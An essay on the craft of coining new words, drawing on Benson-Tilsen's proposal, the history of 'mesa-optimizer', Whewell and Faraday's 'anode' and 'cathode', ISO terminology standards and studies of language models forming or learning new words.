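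Greek doesn't support this. "Mesa" means inside or within, and the related prefix "meso-" means middle, as in Mesopotamia, the land between the rivers. "Meta" can mean after, beyond or even among, so the two words nearly overlap. "Inner optimizer" would have matched the Greek and needed no explanation, but it kept leading people to imagine several optimizers emerging inside one network, when Hubinger and colleagues meant the network as a whole. The more opaque "mesa-optimizer" was better at avoiding this mistake, and they warn readers in their paper not to take it to mean a subsystem or subagent.

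English speakers bring their own associations to it. The post *meta mesa and mountains* points out that a mesa is a mountain with its top cut off. The post also complains that "meta-" tends to mark the more powerful version of a thing, while people worry about mesa-optimizers because they might be more powerful than whatever produced them.

The term spread anyway. LessWrong's *mesa optimization* page collects posts by many authors, including one from March 2023 called "Clarifying mesa-optimization". A popular explanation, Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), repeated the false etymology. That etymology may even have helped, because "one level down" is easy to remember and leads to the right idea. The prefix also made it easy to coin "mesa-objective" for the goal such a network pursues. But the paper also gave the field a detailed account of a danger it wanted to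 discuss, and a single case can't show how much of the term's success was due to the word itself.

### Help from machines

In 2023 Benson-Tilsen used ChatGPT as an index to language, asking it for existing words, invented words or roots in other languages. He wanted a word that relates to a valley as "foothill" relates to a mountain, and after a little prodding it suggested "rimdale". He liked this enough to use it without comment in the hermeneutic-net essay that September. He got "upspark", his name for an idea that flies off and is lost during intense thinking, after asking in several ways. For "parathesizers", his replacement for "tools for thinking", the model provided only the Greek verb "paratithemi". He recognised the root of "synthesis" in it, made an English noun, and decided that such tools are good for putting things beside each other. As he puts it, "Taste has to be exerted",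 since in each case he also had to recognise the good answer.

An older system had already tested this division of labour. Mizrahi, Yardeni Seelig and Shahaf (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, automated the way the Academy of the Hebrew Language replaces foreign words. Most Hebrew nouns combine a root, usually three consonants that carry the core meaning, with a pattern of vowels and affixes that often indicates a category such as tools or professions. Given "palette", the program gathered dictionary definitions, picked out important words such as "color" and "mix", and found their Hebrew roots. It then combined these roots with patterns common among related words and kept the results that looked most like Hebrew, including "matsbe'a", from the root for colour and a pattern for instruments. The program also made compounds and blends.

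The researchers took 20 foreign words for which the Academy had recorded suggestions. Four students had two minutes per word to propose their own, then saw the program's output and had one more minute. In a survey, 177 Hebrew speakers rated the suggestions for suitability, likability and creativity. The program's words won 35 to 40% of comparisons with the Academy's and 27 to 41% of comparisons with the students' first attempts. They made up 29% of all suggestions, but 10% of the best quarter and 53% of the worst quarter.

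The program was more useful as a prompt for the students. For "guardhouse", they took a rare root from its output and combined it with a better pattern, one used for places, to make "zkifiyah", the highest-scoring word overall. Before they saw the output, the students' best word beat the Academy's best on the combined score for six of the source words (30%), and afterwards for nine (45%). The figure could not have fallen, because the second count used the best word from either round. There was also no comparison group that received an extra minute without the program's help. The program's failures included a compound for "deodorant" meaning roughly "thwart-sweat", which is accurate but unpleasant. For "periphery" it used roots meaning "margin" and "out", which people who live there might resent. The Academy had dropped that word from its agenda after proposals based on "margin" caused a public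 outcry.

Language models have since become far more fluent at this. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave 24 students and 24 models the same eight tasks, half on forming words and half on metaphor. The models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The students were not native speakers of English, and the scoring tool was built on GPT-4, so this small difference is weak evidence of who makes better words. For a person who relies completely on chatbots, models offered regular formations such as "chatreliant" and "botdependent", while one student wrote "LLMoron". That student's answers were the most unusual of all 48 sets, yet the automatic scorer put them in the middle of the human ranking.

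Models also repeat themselves, which matters to anyone who wants five different candidates. In the metaphor tasks, words such as "tiny", "furry" and "pocket-sized" recurred across models. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) reports the same repetition in a small model, Llama-3-8B, whose slang definitions mention the invented word "flumplen" so often that it ranks among the typical words of two separate topics. Models may also coin words unasked. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) noticed a model doing this when they questioned it about a new word they had taught it.

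The most direct comparison with human wordmakers is *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, October 2026), which gave 21 models the building blocks of recent Korean words that the models could not define, and asked for the finished words. The best model, GPT-5.6 sol, reproduced the human word in 63% of cases. The average was 37% for commercial models and 11% for models with downloadable weights. Models that missed the exact word often still built one in the same way, and overall the method of formation matched the human one 82% of the time. Adding a description of the concept hardly improved the commercial models' average, which suggests that they worked mainly from the pieces. The researchers supplied those pieces, but finding them is a large part of the work in Benson-Tilsen's procedure. Matching the human word is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a better word would count as a miss.

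Kim and colleagues also placed four copies of a model in a simulated online community, gave them the situation in which a real word had arisen, and let them talk. When the copies just conversed, they settled on a new name in 8 to 24% of sessions. Giving them realistic characters and a social setting raised this to between 38 and 84%, and adding a neutral sentence that listed the Korean ways of forming words raised it to about 90%. With all of these, 32% of the names were abbreviations, compared with 16% of the human originals. When the sentence mentioned only shortening, the share rose to 44%. The simulation covered 25 words, with one run each, so the percentages are rough. Still, listing methods had a large effect on whether the models coined anything, and the wording of the list influenced what they coined. If a model is given Benson-Tilsen's 26 methods, or only a few favourites, the choice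 of methods will probably shape the candidates.

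## Sharing the work and judging the results

Benson-Tilsen wants people to make words together mainly because others know words, examples and metaphors that he doesn't. A person looking for a word may need a metaphor from someone else's trade, or a root from a language they have never studied. He suspects that many people would gladly name each other's ideas but haven't told each other.

He first proposes a shared online space where people post requests for terms. If two people want the same word, their combined examples narrow down the idea, and a morpheme that is hard to design becomes worth the effort. Members could also help someone else name an idea, which he calls midwifing a word. Specialists would contribute what they know. Someone who studies how morphemes change their sounds when combined, for instance, could make a new prefix easier to attach.

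He also suggests that the group write guides and keep records of its attempts, including the idea, the candidate words and why each one worked or failed. His most ambitious suggestion is a written morphemicon, or stock of morphemes, that would include any morpheme from any language if its meaning isn't already listed. People could use a language model to search it by meaning. He has a partial prototype of a related tool, "radix", which builds trees of related words from Wiktionary.

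A larger stock of prefixes and stems multiplies the number of words a group can form. With 50 prefixes and 1,000 stems, it can form 50,000 two-part words, and one more prefix adds another 1,000. Most of these would be useless, but people who knew the pieces could often guess the meaning of a useful one. English speakers could also revive pieces they already have. They say "refer", "defer" and "infer" without hearing a meaning in "-fer", though it comes from the Latin for "carry".

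Speakers of polysynthetic languages, which pack many morphemes into a single word, offer a possible test of whether a richer stock of morphemes helps people think. Benson-Tilsen guesses that their morphemes are no richer in abstract fields than anyone else's, and that they are no more practised at inventing new ones on the fly, so he doesn't expect them to be unusually good at difficult thinking. If those guesses are wrong, he predicts that these speakers should have an advantage, other things being equal.

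Benson-Tilsen is less sure that there is a craft to share. A critic could say that he defends the modest claim that people can pool what they know, then returns to the bolder claim that they could develop a teachable skill. He answers "Fair enough" and grants that the case for shared effort is more solid. He also allows that coining words may be too individual for a shared craft to exist.

### What came of the proposal

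Benson-Tilsen first invited readers to a group on the chat service Zulip, then edited the essay to direct them to a Discord server instead. One later LessWrong post, "The Ease Disease" from November 2025, links to the essay, as do five comments written between June 2024 and May 2026. These links show that people still cite the essay, but not how much word-making happened in the Discord group.

In the comments under the essay, one reader tried the idea by naming something they had repeatedly failed to get across, a boundary that starts soft and gets firmer the harder someone pushes. They chose "oobleck", after the mixture of cornflour and water that behaves this way. Another participant had already come up with the same word for a similar idea, that a thought stands out more strongly when someone tests it. The coincidence suggests that the metaphor comes easily to people. But the ideas differ,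 so a group that adopted both would have to distinguish them, perhaps with compounds such as the first reader's "oobleck-boundaries".

In the same thread, a commenter responded to two of Benson-Tilsen's requests. Benson-Tilsen had asked for more flexible pronouns, and the commenter pointed him to languages with extra grammatical persons and to Lojban, a constructed language. He had also asked for a term for a word that someone uses in two ways in different contexts while treating it as one. The commenter suggested "(partially) parametrized concepts". Benson-Tilsen turned this down and clarified what he wanted, but he didn't get a word for it. The exchanges fit his concession, since the commenter helped by knowing something he didn't rather than by applying a method.

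### Where scientists wrote their methods down

Benson-Tilsen writes that scientists seem to have some skill at naming, and asks "where is it written down?" He mentions the formal naming rules of chemistry and biology and two books on Greek and Latin in scientific terms. William Whewell, whose coinages Benson-Tilsen admires, gave a fuller answer in a set of aphorisms on the language of science, which he published in 1840 and included with additions in his *Novum organon renovatum* (1858).

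Whewell's "supreme rule" is that terms must allow people to state true general propositions simply and clearly. In his example, an anatomist shouldn't call a whale a fish, because whales have warm blood and suckle their young, which would make general statements about the bodies of fish false. People discussing the whale fishery can call it a fish, because what they say depends on the animal living in water and on how people catch it. The rule is similar to Benson-Tilsen's "gold standard" of a sentence that is clumsy without the new word, but stricter. "Bumfle" meets that standard, though hardly anyone needs it to state a general truth.

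Whewell is also slower to coin words. He prefers to give an old word a fixed technical meaning, and would coin a new one only where the old one can't be kept unambiguous. He lets the names of things come from almost anywhere, such as the place where a mineral was found, but wants descriptive terms to have meaningful parts. He rejects numbered names, along with a botanist's plan to name species by changing the last syllable, as in "Fonna-e" and "Fonna-i". He objects that new species would upset the order and that such names give the imagination nothing to take hold of. The second objection also applies to "sproyp" and "plohg" from Benson-Tilsen's grid.

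Following such rules doesn't ensure that a word will catch on. Within a few pages, Whewell himself uses or recommends "physicist" and "electrostatics", which are now ordinary words, but also "thermotics" for the science of heat, "tidology" for the study of tides and "idiopts" for colour-blind people. All five follow familiar patterns, so good formation can't explain why only the first two caught on.

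In 1834 Whewell helped the physicist Michael Faraday, who was using electricity to break substances down, name the two surfaces where the current enters and leaves the substance. Faraday made an unusually exact request in his letter to Whewell of 24 April. He expected the prevailing view of electricity to "soon pass away" and wanted names that would outlast it, so he based them on the Earth. If the Earth's magnetism came from a current running from east to west, and the experimenter lined up the sample with that current, one surface would face east and the other west. "Eastode" and "westode" would have expressed this, but he understood that no scholar would tolerate them.

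Whewell proposed "anode" and "cathode", from the Greek for "way up" and "way down", after the rising and setting of the sun. Faraday replied on 3 May that everyone he had shown the words to first took "anode" to mean "no way". He added that it would be better to offer no new word than one unlikely to enter common use. He then suggested other pairs. On 6 May, Whewell rejected "Alphode" and "Betode" because they express a difference but not an opposition, and "Voltode" and "Galvanode" partly because nobody would remember which was which.

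Faraday wrote on 15 May that he had adopted "anode", "cathode", "anion", "cation" and "ion", though he expected to have little use for "ion", which is now probably the most familiar of the five. The names also survived the discovery of the electron in 1897, as he had hoped. This is the best example of what Benson-Tilsen proposes. Faraday had a real need and explained it clearly, Whewell supplied the Greek, and early listeners gave feedback. But the words succeeded partly because of who made them. Faraday met "hot objections", which disappeared when he "held up the shield" of Whewell's authority.

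The modern counterpart of the aphorisms is ISO 704, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for terminology work. The 2000 edition (ISO, 2000) listed seven principles for forming terms: transparency, consistency, appropriateness, linguistic economy, derivability, linguistic correctness and preference for native language. Most have a counterpart among Benson-Tilsen's criteria, including transparency and economy, which conflict. The American Translators Association notes that short terms are usually less transparent, and mentions a fruit-fly gene called Cheap Date, a name that even a geneticist found murky until he learned that flies with a mutation in the gene are susceptible to alcohol. The preference for native language goes against Benson-Tilsen's readiness to borrow morphemes from anywhere.

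The standard also covers what happens after someone has coined a term. Under ISO (2009), a committee marks one term for each concept as preferred and others as admitted or deprecated. It deprecates "fireproof", for example, as less accurate than "fire-resistant". Specialists have to accept and use a term before it can count as preferred. ISO's *Terminology work* (2022) is the current edition.

This procedure works only if a field already agrees on its concepts, and alignment research has not reached that point. Whewell saw the same difficulty in the mineralogy of his day, and thought it could have no permanent names until mineralogists knew which minerals were distinct species. Researchers still disagree about what an agent is, so an official list of alignment terms would be premature, but they can use his advice on individual words.

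### Judging a word after its release

The clearest sign that a new word has succeeded is that people who had no part in making it use it. Acronyms, one kind of coinage, rarely achieve this. In *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*, Barnett and Doubleday (2020) found over a million different acronyms in more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts published between 1950 and 2019. Scientists used just over 2,000 of them regularly, about 0.2%, while 79% appeared fewer than ten times. Reuse also declined over the period.

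These figures don't give the odds that others will adopt a word like "mesa-optimizer", because authors often make an acronym only to save space in one paper, and it usually shortens a phrase that readers could understand anyway. The study does show that publishing an abbreviation does very little to get others to adopt it. A term could also be rare because few people work on its subject, so a wordmaker should compare how much it is used with how many people have reason to use it.

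A well-constructed word isn't guaranteed to be used, either. The Academy of the Hebrew Language offered "biyush" as a replacement for "sheyming", a loanword from the English "shaming". "Biyush" combines the Hebrew root for shame with a regular pattern for action nouns, so any Hebrew speaker can understand it. Speakers still favored the loanword, which they already knew.

A word can also spread while people misunderstand it. The coiner could give readers the definition, ask whether the word applies to each of a dozen unfamiliar cases, and count how often their answers match the coiner's own. Benson-Tilsen got one such answer by accident from the reader who classed pidgins as parasystemic. Frequent disagreement would show that the definition needs work.

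### Newcomers and changing meanings

Benson-Tilsen credits Yulia Ponomarenko with the objection that jargon makes verbal overshadowing worse. Newcomers feel pressure to pick up the group's words, learn to use them in the usual sentences, and so never find out that they don't understand them. He calls this worrisome and hopes newcomers will feel free not to pretend they understand. He also recommends explaining words through concrete examples.

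The first part of this reply relies on newcomers, who are the least able to do what it recommends. If established scientists dropped their objections to "anode" when they heard Whewell's name, a newcomer is unlikely to resist a whole group. The advice about examples is better because the coiner can follow it by publishing a few clear cases and a few near misses along with the word.

Jargon may also drive newcomers away. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the trade-off and would treat places in the vocabulary as a limited resource. But he thinks people who really want to enter a field will learn the words they need, or make them. This is plausible for a determined student, but less so for a researcher from a neighbouring field who wants to borrow a single result.

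A word can lose its meaning even after people have understood it. Benson-Tilsen's example is "AI safety", which he says originally meant "AI notkilleveryoneism", the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. The replacement would be hard to use for anything milder, but it is long and sounds clumsy.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine words that keep two meanings at once. "Alignment" suggests to the public that a system is in line with human values, while engineers may measure only a narrow substitute, such as how well it satisfies a model of people's preferences. A speaker can benefit from the broad meaning and retreat to the narrow one when challenged. They call this "glosslighting", and find it in "agent", "hallucination" and "reasoning" too. It requires only a misunderstanding that the speaker could have foreseen, not an intention to deceive.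 Their evidence is the wording of papers, advertisements and headlines, which shows that both meanings are in use but not how many readers are misled.

They recommend that researchers use literal technical terms or coin words without the misleading associations. They recall the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in the 1970s advised programmers to call a part of a program something like "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND", and then see whether they could convince anyone that it understood. Labels like this aren't misleading, but nobody could hold a conversation using them.

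Their own coinage has the problem they describe. "Glosslighting" joins "glossary" to "gaslight", and most readers will take gaslighting to be deliberate manipulation. They explain in a footnote that neither gaslighting nor glosslighting has to be intentional, but they argue elsewhere that such disclaimers don't excuse a misleading term.

People disagree about which meaning of a term to protect, so returning to older meanings wouldn't settle the matter. Benson-Tilsen regrets that "AI safety" no longer refers to the threat of extinction, while LaCroix and colleagues regard fears of superintelligence as part of the hype that loaded words encourage.

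### New words for talking to machines

A separate argument for new words comes from research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They cite researchers who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. New words would let people refer to such concepts briefly and combine them with ordinary language.

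A new name would also guard against reading human concepts into a machine. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give whatever it tracks a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment. They face the same objection as Benson-Tilsen, that existing words are enough. They answer that a long description may be possible but is hard to build on, whereas people can use the word "house" to make "houseboat" and "courthouse".

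*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for teaching such words to a model. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word such as "single". They added "Give me a [new word] answer" to ordinary questions and paired each question with one response that showed the intended quality and one that didn't. Training adjusted the new word's embedding to make the first response more likely, relative to both the second response and the original model. The rest of the model stayed fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

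They taught it words for seven qualities. For each word, they used 700 questions with three sample responses each, then tested it on 100 other questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. For example, the model normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, and the examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. That word closed 98% of the gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. The words for short answers, flattery, refusals, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" closed between 95% and 105%. The word for long answers closed only 36%.

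The method didn't always beat simply putting examples in the prompt. In a separate test, five examples produced short answers 92% of the time, compared with 74% for a trained word. The trained word did better, by 67% to 28%, at producing answers that a stronger model would rate as more probable, a quality that is harder to show by example. Gemma did poorly when it had to learn the original seven qualities from ten examples in the prompt, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well. Specially trained words may therefore be less useful for more capable models.

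The researchers also asked Gemma what the new words meant. One synonym it gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". When they replaced the trained word with "lack" and asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not received the training, fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in ways that people wouldn't expect. The label may be too strong for "lack", since a person asked for a lack answer might also guess that something should be left out. Most other single synonyms worked much less well. The best for each quality closed 39% of the gap on average, while longer descriptions that Gemini compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire closed 83%.

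Teaching a word to a model avoids most of the difficulties of coining one for people. The word doesn't need to sound pleasant or have memorable parts, its meaning can't drift unless someone retrains the model, and nobody has to persuade the model to adopt it. But the researchers only let the model read the new words, not write them, so it couldn't use them to develop its own ideas. As in the experiments with aliens, the researchers had also fixed most of the concepts before they taught the words, and they could collect thousands of examples.

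The researchers checked a definition by replacing the word with it and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. People who coin words could run a similar test on readers. They could give one group the new word with its examples and another group only the written definition, then ask both to sort the same new cases. If the groups' answers differed, the definition would be missing something that the examples had taught.
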